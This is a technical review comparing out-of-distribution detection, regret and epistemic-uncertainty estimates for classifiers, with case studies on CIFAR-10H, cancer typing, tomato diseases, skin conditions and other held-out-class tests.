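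### The best detector ignores the labels

Paplhám and colleagues argue that OOD detection has a different goal, even for a perfect score. Suppose a detector can distinguish three kinds of test photographs, which occur in the shares below.

| What the photograph shows | Share of known images | Share of unseen images | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whiskers | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Grass | 30% | 30% | 1 |
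| Wheels | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |

Flagging the photographs with whiskers catches 60% of the unseen images and raises false alarms on 10% of the known ones. Flagging those with grass as well catches 90%, with false alarms on 40%. Any other order catches fewer unseen images for the same share of false alarms. Starting with grass catches only 30%, with false alarms on 30%. The best score for each kind of photograph is therefore its share of the unseen images divided by its share of the known ones or, for continuous inputs, the ratio of the two probability densities. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The AUROC of this order is 0.825, the highest that any order of the three kinds can reach.

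The table contains no labels, predictions or loss, so it does not determine the classifier's regret. If the known photographs with whiskers are all foxes and the classifier always recognises foxes, its regret on them is zero, yet the best detector flags them first. If the classifier often confuses cars with trucks, much of its regret is on the photographs with wheels, which the detector flags last. Li and colleagues similarly argue that epistemic uncertainty can vanish while a new class stays unfamiliar. More training data reduce regret but leave the density ratio unchanged.

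Paplhám and colleagues also simulated a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. They computed the best possible score for each task and compared the 20% of inputs that each score selected. The selections for OOD detection and regret shared at most about half their inputs. The simulation places sparse data, noise and a hard-to-fit function in separate regions, so it shows that the best scores for different tasks can select different inputs, but not how often they do.

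### Fourteen methods ranked by both tasks

Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on both tasks to see whether the difference matters in practice. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and eight other image sets with several labels per image, on subjects such as plankton and tree species. They also used APPA-REAL, in which several people guess the age of each face. They treated the distribution of annotators' answers for each image as its true label probabilities.

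For the regret task, they sorted the test images by a method's epistemic score and averaged the regret of the remaining images as they rejected more of the uncertain ones. They scaled the result so that the best possible order scores 0 and a random order scores 1. The next table gives rank correlations between the resulting rankings of the methods, using log loss for the image sets and absolute error for ages.

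| Data | Regret task, two seeds | Regret and near OOD | Regret and far OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Eight further sets (median) | 0.71 | – | 0.21 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Training noise cannot explain the low values for CIFAR-10H, because two seeds of the regret task give nearly the same ranking. The rankings are less stable on three of the eight further datasets, and the medians exclude them. On the other five, the correlation with OOD detection ranges from −0.05 to 0.52.

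Some methods change rank a lot. The table below shows seven of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, with ranks in brackets. DDU is the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights a network passes through late in training. SNGP combines spectral normalisation with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. PostNet, NatPN and the method in the third row are evidential methods.

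| Method | Near-OOD AUROC (higher is better) | Regret task (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.153 (1) |
| PostNet | 0.837 (6) | 0.576 (13) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.370 (3) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 1.858 (14) |

NatPN comes last on both tasks, and without it the correlation falls from 0.18 to about −0.03. But fourteen methods are a small sample. If we treat them as a random sample of possible methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value between roughly −0.4 and 0.65.

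The ranking also depends on the loss. The evidential network ranks first under log loss and thirteenth under the Brier loss. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings under two different losses have a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44. Regret and OOD detection correlate about as strongly under the Brier and 0/1 losses, at 0.22 to 0.53. These results support Paplhám and colleagues' advice to state which decision an estimate is for, but they do not show that OOD detection is an unusually bad proxy for regret.

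A method can place well in the regret ranking and still have high regret. The evidential network is the best at ordering its own errors, but its average regret before scaling is the highest of all fourteen methods and about six times that of the deep ensemble. The scaling is meant to let the uncertainty score be judged separately from the predictions. Someone choosing a classifier would need both the ranking and the unscaled regret.

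### Aleatoric scores find regret too

On the held-out classes of de Jong and colleagues, the aleatoric estimate did about as well as the epistemic one. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate ranked the images by log-loss regret slightly or clearly better than the epistemic estimate for 13 of the 14 methods. For the deep ensemble, the two results were 0.450 and 0.478.

The data explain much of the correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87 under log loss, a figure missing from the dispute over correlated estimates. A network trained on one label per image probably becomes too confident about images on which people disagree, and log loss penalises this heavily. Training on the annotator distributions lowered the correlation on all eight further sets. Under 0/1 loss, the correlation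 on CIFAR-10H was only 0.22.

When the two true quantities correlate this strongly, a dataset can hardly show whether a method separates them. A more demanding dataset would contain images like the following two invented examples. Annotators split evenly between two labels on the first image and the classifier predicts the same split, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.69 and the regret is 0. Annotators all agree that the second image shows a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the regret is 0.60. A system meant to avoid errors should reject the ambiguous image first, while one meant to avoid regret should first reject the image of the cat.

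Paplhám and colleagues prove that a system with limits on both its error and its regret should reject images according to a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × regret,

with λ between ½ and 1. Separate estimates of the two would therefore be valuable if they were accurate. On the two further sets where error and regret differed most, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate, in the median over methods.

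### From CIFAR-100 to a class left out of CIFAR-10

None of these OOD tests removed a class from training. The near set for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 other classes. For the eight further datasets, the OOD images come from other datasets in the same suite, so a turkey classifier, for example, may have to flag images of plankton. The near set for APPA-REAL consists of drawings, dolls, statues and animals that a face detector had misidentified as human faces. These images come closest to a held-out class, since no age label is correct for them, and they gave the highest correlation with the regret ranking (0.64).

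The likelihood-ratio argument covers any unseen input, including a missing class, but applying the low rank correlations to leave-one-class-out tests is an inference. An experimenter could check it directly with CIFAR-10H by training each method without cats, measuring its AUROC on cats, and computing its regret on the other nine classes after discarding any votes for "cat". Repeating this for all ten classes would show whether the methods that best detect missing classes also best order their errors on known images.

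### Errors that all the members share

An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members make. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. They divide reducible error into variance, the scatter of trained models around their average, and bias, the distance between that average and the truth. The usual estimates measure only the variance. Bias can arise even when the model family contains the truth, because training on limited data requires regularisation, which favours simple functions.

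In regression, bias that the epistemic estimate misses can be counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose each network in an ensemble predicts a mean and a noise variance, the true noise variance is 0.01, and every predicted mean is too high by 0.5. The squared errors average 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, so each network fits a noise variance of about 0.26. The predicted means are identical, so the epistemic estimate is zero, and the aleatoric estimate includes the 0.25 due to bias, even though that error is entirely reducible.

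Jiménez and colleagues fitted a deep ensemble to a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and slowly on the right, where there is a lot. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. On the left, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, although its predictions there were clearly wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues also found that ensembles miss part of the variance. They trained networks on 20 independently drawn datasets, with ten random seeds each, to measure how much predictions vary with both the data and the seed. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was lower than this total because its members share one dataset. The other methods they tested also gave estimates that were too low. They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on what better knowledge could remove, and checking for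 bias separately on validation data. All their demonstrations use regression, which they chose because it makes the problem easier to see.

A held-out-class test does not detect shared bias on known classes. If cats are the held-out class, an ensemble whose members all confuse the same two dog breeds could still disagree about every cat and achieve a high AUROC.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, offers a partial reply for classifiers with two labels. The variance of the predictions is 0.01 for all inputs for which half the members predict 0.6 and half predict 0.8. If 70% of these inputs have the positive label, the predictions' average squared distance from that frequency is also 0.01. If 90% do, the average squared distance is 0.05, and the reported uncertainty is too low. Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if the variance and the average squared distance are equal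 for every such group. The check needs only one label per input, so it works on ordinary datasets.

But it compares averages over groups of inputs. If half the inputs in the group have a true probability of 1 and the other half 0.4, the frequency is 0.7 and the model passes, even though its average prediction of 0.7 is off by 0.3 on every input. Hoarau acknowledges the difference and presents the two accounts as complementary. Bias at individual inputs may be impossible to estimate, but a user can check whether a reported spread is right on average over the inputs where the model reports it. Hoarau also proves that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the average prediction.

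### Simulated targets with a known posterior

Regret compares the classifier with one true answer, so a lucky guess has no regret. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object that luck should not count as knowledge. They average the excess error over every true function that the training data leave plausible, weighting each by its probability. Under squared loss, this gives

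epistemic uncertainty = posterior variance + (prediction − posterior mean)².

For example, suppose 4 and 6 are equally plausible values given the data, and a model predicts 9. The posterior variance is 1 and the prediction is 4 away from the posterior mean of 5, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 + 16 = 17. An ensemble whose members all predict 9 would give an estimate of zero. A model that predicts 6 has an epistemic uncertainty of 2, even if the true value is 6.

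Nobody knows which functions are plausible for real data, so Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real tables and simulated the targets. They drew each true function from a known distribution, added known noise, and computed which functions remained plausible given the training sample. They varied the family of functions, the noise and the coverage of the data to create 312 tasks, and tested 17 methods on them.

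The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, which supports Jiménez and colleagues' complaint about bias. Methods did better when the true functions came from a distribution like their prior, but the best and worst methods stayed the same.

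One of the experiments closely resembles a held-out-class test. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red ones. Most red wines have measurements far from those of white wines, and a simple distance score reached an AUROC of 0.98. The ranking of the methods on this task agreed well with their ranking by true epistemic uncertainty (Kendall's W = 0.89, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.78 for two rankings).

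They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. Agreement fell to between 0.49 and 0.64, equivalent to rank correlations from −0.02 to 0.28. A deep ensemble detected red wines best, with an AUROC of 0.666, while the two methods with the most accurate epistemic estimates overall scored 0.534 and 0.547. A classifier trained with labels for both colours reached 0.954, so the measurements could still be used to tell red wines from white.

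If classification behaves similarly, an easily separated held-out class may reveal more about a method's epistemic estimates than one that lies among the known classes. This remains untested, because the benchmark covers only regression and wines of every colour have a quality score. Evidence from images is also mixed. Paplhám and colleagues found that the methods ranked almost identically on near and far OOD sets for CIFAR-10, with a correlation of 0.92.

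The simulations also support the idea, from work on feature collapse, that preserving distances between inputs improves uncertainty estimates based on a single network's features. Spectral normalisation, which helps to preserve these distances, raised the correlation with true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11 for four such methods. It made no difference for ensembles or dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions.

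### Putting removed data back

If epistemic uncertainty is what more data could reduce, an experimenter can add data and see what changes. *The Evaluation and Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), a preprint from Sandia National Laboratories, describes such a test:

1. Choose regions of the input space that contain plenty of data, and remove most of the examples there from the training set.
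2. Train a classifier on what remains and record its epistemic score for test inputs in those regions.
3. Return the removed training examples and train again.
4. For each test input, record a gain of 1 if only the new classifier is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise.
5. Check whether inputs with higher scores had larger gains.

The gain is a noisy measurement of regret. In the example with the 70/30 split, if the old classifier answers "dog" and the new one answers "cat", the gain is 1 when the label is "cat" (probability 0.7) and −1 when it is "dog" (probability 0.3). The average gain is 0.4, which equals the regret. The test therefore needs only one label per input, provided the larger training set produces a nearly optimal classifier.

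The preprint applies the procedure to about 143,000 artificial points in two classes. With a Gaussian process classifier, the rank correlation between score and gain was 0.108 for mutual information and 0.121 for the entropy of the prediction, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. Low correlations are partly unavoidable because the gain of a single input can take only three values. The preprint suggests that entropy did well because few test points were ambiguous. Sharp photographs of a held-out class are also rarely ambiguous.

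The scores differed much more in scale. Mutual information differed from the actual gain in accuracy by 0.025 on average, and entropy by 0.393. After the experimenters learned a correction from a second set of removed regions, the errors fell to 0.018 for mutual information and 0.015 for entropy. An AUROC would not have shown the difference in scale, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

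Regret on real images also falls as the training set grows. For networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues measured an average log-loss regret of 2.19 with 2,000 labeled images and 0.59 with 10,000. A network trained on 45,000 images had a regret of 0.34.

High regret does not necessarily make an image worth labelling. When Paplhám and colleagues selected new training images by their true regret on seven of the eight further sets, the retrained classifiers were generally no better than with random selection, and sometimes worse. On APPA-REAL, selection by true regret beat random selection, but ordinary uncertainty scores generally did better still. An odd image can have high regret even if labelling it would not improve the predictions for any other image. Labelling is more likely to help when a whole class is missing, because labels for a few hundred images of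 cats would probably improve the predictions for all the other cats.

The Sandia procedure resembles a leave-one-class-out test, except that it removes a region of the inputs and keeps all the labels. A compromise would be to remove one kind of example from within a class. For example, an experimenter could train a classifier to recognise dogs without any poodles in the training set, record its uncertainty on poodles, then add poodles to the training set and measure the gain. If the original classifier already classified poodles as dogs, the gain would be zero and low uncertainty would be correct.

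### In defence of held-out classes

Measuring regret directly requires repeated labels, which few datasets have, and some of those datasets are small. One of the eight further sets, of magnetic resonance images, has only about 250 images outside its test set, and its regret rankings from different seeds were unrelated. A leave-one-class-out test needs only ordinary labels and at least three classes.

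A limited number of votes also makes the reference noisy. With fifty votes, a share of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the 0/1 regret of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.13. Under log loss, this noise gives even a perfect predictor some apparent regret. If the true split is 70/30, a classifier that predicts exactly that has an average apparent regret of about 0.01 with fifty votes and about 0.12 with five.

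Collecting more votes would not correct mistakes that annotators share. Suppose a tiny photograph shows a cat that an expert would recognise, but 30% of annotators see a dog. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 is more accurate than the crowd, yet its log-loss regret against the votes is 0.78. Paplhám and colleagues therefore call the annotator distribution a benchmark reference and do not claim it is the truth.

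Annotator distributions also cover only the listed classes. The fifty votes for a CIFAR-10 image are divided among ten labels, so they provide no reference for an eleventh kind of object, which is the case a held-out class tests.

Detecting a missing class and finding regret can also be the same task. Suppose a classifier trained without cats is always right about the other nine classes, and the best possible predictor is allowed to answer "cat". If an image with a given appearance has probability u of being a cat, the classifier's expected error is u and the best possible error is the smaller of u and 1 − u. The 0/1 regret is therefore 2u − 1 when u is above one half, and zero otherwise. Since u increases with the ratio of the density of cat images to that of other images, the best detector also ranks the images correctly by regret.

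This result depends on counting the missing label as something the classifier could learn. If the labels stay fixed at nine, a cat has no true label probabilities, so its regret is undefined. The result also fails when the classifier makes avoidable mistakes on known classes. If it often confuses ships with trucks, a good estimate of regret should be high for those images as well as for cats, but the AUROC would count the high scores on ships and trucks as false alarms.

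## Studies in medicine and other fields with unseen classes

Unseen classes occur naturally in medicine, farming and astronomy because some diseases and objects are too rare to supply enough training examples. Several research groups have tested how classifiers handle such classes. Most used a single split of the classes instead of holding out each class in turn, and scored inputs by total uncertainty, distance or similar measures rather than mutual information.

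### Cancer types absent from training

MacDonald, Foley and colleagues (2023), in *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics*, trained networks to identify a cancer's original type from its gene activity. Doctors need this information when a cancer has spread and they cannot find the tumour where it began. The training data contained 8,202 samples of 32 cancer types, all from original tumours in one collection. The 1,332 test samples included tumours that had spread and samples from two other collections. Some belonged to 25 types absent from training.

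The study compared a single ordinary network, the same network with Monte Carlo dropout, a version with dropout and spectral normalisation, and an ensemble of networks with both. All four had the same architecture, settings and validation loss, so differences in accuracy on familiar data could not explain differences in uncertainty. On the known types, accuracy fell from about 97% on validation data to between 80.3% and 82.0% on test data.

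MacDonald and colleagues measured only total uncertainty (entropy), because a single network gives no epistemic estimate. All four models had higher average entropy on unseen types than on known ones. The three approximate Bayesian models (those with dropout) had higher entropy than the single network on unseen types, but also on the known types in the test data, so their higher entropy does not show that they detect unseen types better. Comparing the four models' AUROCs would show whether they do.

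Some unseen types caused hardly any uncertainty. All four models classified all 40 samples of acral melanoma as cutaneous melanoma and gave them the lowest median entropy of any unseen type. Acral melanoma occurs on the palms and soles and under the nails. The models also labelled all three samples of fibrolamellar carcinoma, a rare liver cancer, as another liver cancer. The median entropy of these samples was 0.1 for the single network and 0.29 with dropout alone, but 1.8 with spectral normalisation and 1.5 for the ensemble. One would hope for this kind of improvement from preserving distances between inputs, but there were only three samples.

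MacDonald and colleagues attribute most of the confident errors to the biological similarity between the unseen type and the predicted one. They report no strong evidence of "silent catastrophic failure", in which a network is extremely confident about data far from anything in its training set. They may be right, but a confident error about a closely related cancer can still harm a patient. Classifying an acral melanoma as "cutaneous melanoma" is nearly correct. But the models were also confident when they classified neuroendocrine tumours of the pancreas as pancreatic adenocarcinoma, which is a more serious error because doctors usually treat the two cancers differently.

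An average over all unseen types can hide such failures. Suppose a test set contains 200 samples of unseen types, of which 40 are acral melanomas with an entropy of 0.1 and 160 are other cancers with an entropy of 1.5. The average is 1.22. If every known sample has an entropy of 0.4, the unseen types look three times as uncertain as the known ones, and the AUROC is 0.80. Yet a threshold of 0.5 misses every acral melanoma. Separate averages for each type would reveal this problem, but they could still hide the problem with the pancreatic tumours, whose entropies varied widely. To find that, an experimenter would also have to group the samples by predicted label.

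MacDonald and colleagues also tested whether an uncertainty threshold chosen on validation data still works on test data. They chose thresholds at which the accepted validation samples had an accuracy between 97.5% and 99%, then applied them to test data that included both known and unseen types. Accuracy on the accepted samples fell by an average of 9.24% for the single network and 4.28% for the network with dropout and spectral normalisation. The models scored almost the same, between 93.25% and 93.67%, on a measure based on accuracy and the order of the uncertainty scores. Neither this measure nor AUROC would reveal that a threshold had become too lenient.

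### Two tomato diseases

In *PEOS-Net*, Jansi and Kavitha (2026) trained a classifier on healthy tomato leaves and seven kinds of leaf damage, and held out two diseases, mosaic virus and yellow leaf curl. All the photographs came from PlantVillage, a collection taken under controlled conditions, so the known and unseen leaves differed in disease but not in crop or photographic set-up. The score combined an image's distance from the known classes with an energy score computed from the logits, neither of which measures disagreement between plausible models.

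The AUROC averaged 0.870 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.020, but a threshold that caught 95% of the unseen leaves also flagged about 49% of the known ones. A stricter threshold gave fewer false alarms but missed many more diseased leaves. In one run, the energy score alone wrongly flagged 19 of 800 known leaves and missed 741 of 1,000 unseen ones.

The fixed split supports a comparison between scores on these two diseases. The combined score was better than the energy score alone in all five runs, by 0.013 to 0.027. When Jansi and Kavitha repeatedly resampled the test images from one run, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement was 0.013 to 0.026. Using several seeds accounts for variation in training, and resampling accounts for the choice of photographs, but neither shows whether the improvement would hold for a different pair of diseases. Jansi and Kavitha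 acknowledge that they did not try other held-out classes and that their results may be specific to this pair. The nine kinds of damage form 36 pairs, and testing them all would take fairly little compute because most of the network stays frozen during training.

The tuning also leaked information about the test diseases. Jansi and Kavitha chose the weight of each part of the score using 1,000 photographs that were not in the test set but showed the same two diseases. The effect on AUROC was probably small, since in one run any weight from 0 to 0.5 on the distance part gave a test AUROC between 0.852 and 0.877. Tuning on one disease and testing on the other would avoid the leak.

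### Activities chosen at random

Burns, Boyer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Activity Recognition with Deep Triplet Embeddings*, used three datasets of recordings from motion sensors that people wore during exercise, physiotherapy and everyday activities. The datasets had 7, 12 and 18 activities. In each of five rounds, they trained on a new random selection of 70% of the activities, which was the same for every method. They then tested on all the activities, using recordings of people who were not in the training data.

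The baseline used a network's largest class probability as its confidence. Three other methods compared each new piece of a recording with labelled examples of the same person doing the known activities. They treated a large distance from the nearest examples as a sign of an unknown activity. These methods had AUROCs above 0.8 on all three datasets, and a different one was best on each. The baseline did about as well on the two exercise datasets, but poorly on the one with 18 activities, which includes eating soup, pasta, chips and sandwiches. These activities produce almost the same readings from a wrist sensor, so a held-out activity can closely resemble a known one.

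If five random draws each hold out five of 18 activities, about a fifth of the activities will never be held out. The people in the test also change from round to round, so a low AUROC in one round could be due to those people or to the activities held out.

The distance-based methods also had an advantage in this test that they might not have in practice. Burns and colleagues took the labelled examples from the first half of each recording and the test data from the second half, and they warn that this probably makes their classification results too optimistic. The detection results could be too optimistic as well, because the same activity on another day might lie further from the examples and cause a false alarm. Burns and colleagues call their test of unknown activities "synthetic" and recommend collecting data on activities that are unknown in practice.

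### Rare skin conditions

Dermatologists see a few skin conditions often and hundreds of others rarely. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as known classes and the other 199 as unseen. Some of the unseen conditions had only one case, but together they made up about 22% of the data.

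Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions into three separate groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. No patient appeared in more than one group. Unlike the tomato study, this one used different conditions for choosing settings and for testing. The table shows how the AUROC changed as they added rare conditions to the training data.

| Rare conditions in training | Cases of those conditions | AUROC on 65 other rare conditions |
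| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

Only the first row resembles an ordinary held-out-class test, because that classifier trained on common conditions alone. Its score was the largest class probability. For the other rows, Roy and colleagues gave each rare training condition its own output and summed the probabilities on those outputs to get the score. An extra loss term rewarded the network for recognising that a case was rare, even if it chose the wrong rare condition. Training on some rare conditions evidently helped to detect others. But the number of conditions and the number of cases rose together, so the table cannot show which mattered more.

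Combining five networks with the same pretrained weights but different random starts for their final layers raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.816. The best ensemble combined networks with two kinds of pretraining and reached 0.830. When Roy and colleagues compared the predictions of 40 networks, the method of pretraining made the largest difference and the random start the smallest. This fits the earlier evidence that ensemble members with the same pretrained weights disagree too little. However, two members of the best ensemble were pretrained on a large collection of skin photographs. Because these photographs were unlabelled, nobody can tell whether they included some of the 65 test conditions.

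This test is closer to clinical use than most, because doctors at the same sites had encountered the unseen conditions. Roy and colleagues point out that it may be too strict, since a deployed classifier would also be given cases of rare conditions it had trained on. They graded each condition by the harm it could do if left untreated and balanced the grades between the groups. With an average of only 14 test cases per rare condition, an AUROC for each one would often be unreliable, but a separate result for all the high-risk conditions together is feasible and would be more useful to a doctor than the overall figure.

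### How unknowns met in use differ

Someone had to recognise and label each held-out class in these studies before it could be removed. In use, a classifier also receives unfamiliar inputs that nobody has labelled, including some that belong to no single class. Roy and colleagues, for example, excluded cases with several conditions or several main diagnoses. A patient with both eczema and acne may look unfamiliar to a classifier trained on patients with only one of the two, even though neither disease is new.

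Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a network on nine galaxy shapes from a telescope survey and held out four other kinds, including two kinds of merging galaxies. They used the labels to prepare the data in ways that could affect the results. For four of the nine known shapes, they kept only galaxies on which more than 90% of volunteers agreed, which removes many ambiguous galaxies that would cause false alarms in a full survey. They also cropped each image at a scale that depended on the galaxy's class. The network might have used that scale as a clue, and an astronomer could not choose it this way for an unclassified galaxy. Prakash and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the galaxies their method flags are rare shapes, image faults or poor observations.

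Unknowns are also usually rarer in practice than in these tests, where they made up 44% of the skin cases and 56% of the tomato leaves, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. When unknowns are rare, finding the ones a classifier has missed also takes a lot of labelling. Experts normally check the flagged images, which shows how many alarms were correct. To estimate the number of missed unknowns, they would also have to label a random sample of the unflagged images. If one in 500 of those shows an unknown disease, labelling 1,000 would turn up only about two.

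A new class often comes with a new camera, scanner or site. In the study by MacDonald and colleagues, the unseen cancers could differ from the training data in type, in the laboratory that processed them and in whether the tumour had spread. Known types in the test data could also differ in laboratory and spread, which makes them a fairer comparison than the validation data. But if one laboratory supplied most of the unseen types, differences specific to that laboratory could still explain some of their higher entropy. Comparing known and unseen types within each laboratory, separately for original tumours and tumours that had spread, would reduce this problem.

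A change of source can cause a detector to flag images as outliers even when the classifier still labels them accurately. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports this for radar image classifiers. The detector flagged most images in one collection, which the classifiers still labelled accurately, and fewer in another, on which they were less accurate. The paper concludes that its detector is not a good guide to whether a classifier can still do its task.

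*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of three benchmarks built from 14 medical datasets, distinguishes images with familiar labels but changed imaging conditions from images with unfamiliar content. It tested 24 detection methods on tissue slides, endoscopy and MRI scans, and found that the methods that work best on everyday photographs are probably not the best for medical images. A hospital should therefore be cautious about choosing a method by its AUROC on held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

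Some unknown inputs fall outside the dataset's subject. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, lists objects that are not plants, other crops, flowers that resemble the known classes, and partly hidden leaves. A partly hidden leaf may well have a known disease, while an object that is not a plant has no plant disease to diagnose. Both differ from a held-out tomato disease, and a classifier may handle one kind of unknown much better than another.

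*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) supports this with evidence from lung scans, though its networks outline tumours rather than classify images. In one experiment, a detector was trained on ordinary scans and three out-of-distribution datasets, then tested on a fourth. It flagged scans of distant parts of the body almost perfectly, but on other kinds of chest scan it did worse than a detector trained on examples of them. Training on several kinds of out-of-distribution scan did not fully prepare it for a new kind that resembled the ordinary scans.

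### Testing whether one predicts the other

These studies cannot show whether the method that best detects a held-out class would also best detect unknowns in use, because none of them tested the same models on both. The tomato, activity, skin and galaxy studies took their unseen classes from the same collections as their known ones. The cancer study used other collections, but it did not also hold out types from its training collection.

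The tomato photographs would suit such a comparison. An experimenter could hold out each PlantVillage disease in turn and rank several uncertainty methods by their average AUROC. The experimenter would then use the same networks to score photographs from farms, and rank the methods separately on diseases absent from PlantVillage, on other crops and on objects that are not leaves. Jansi and Kavitha suggest PlantDoc as a source of more realistic images. It is a collection of field photographs, on which classifiers trained in laboratory conditions are much less accurate. The farm photographs would also have to include known diseases, because otherwise a method could get a high AUROC just by separating farm photographs from PlantVillage ones.
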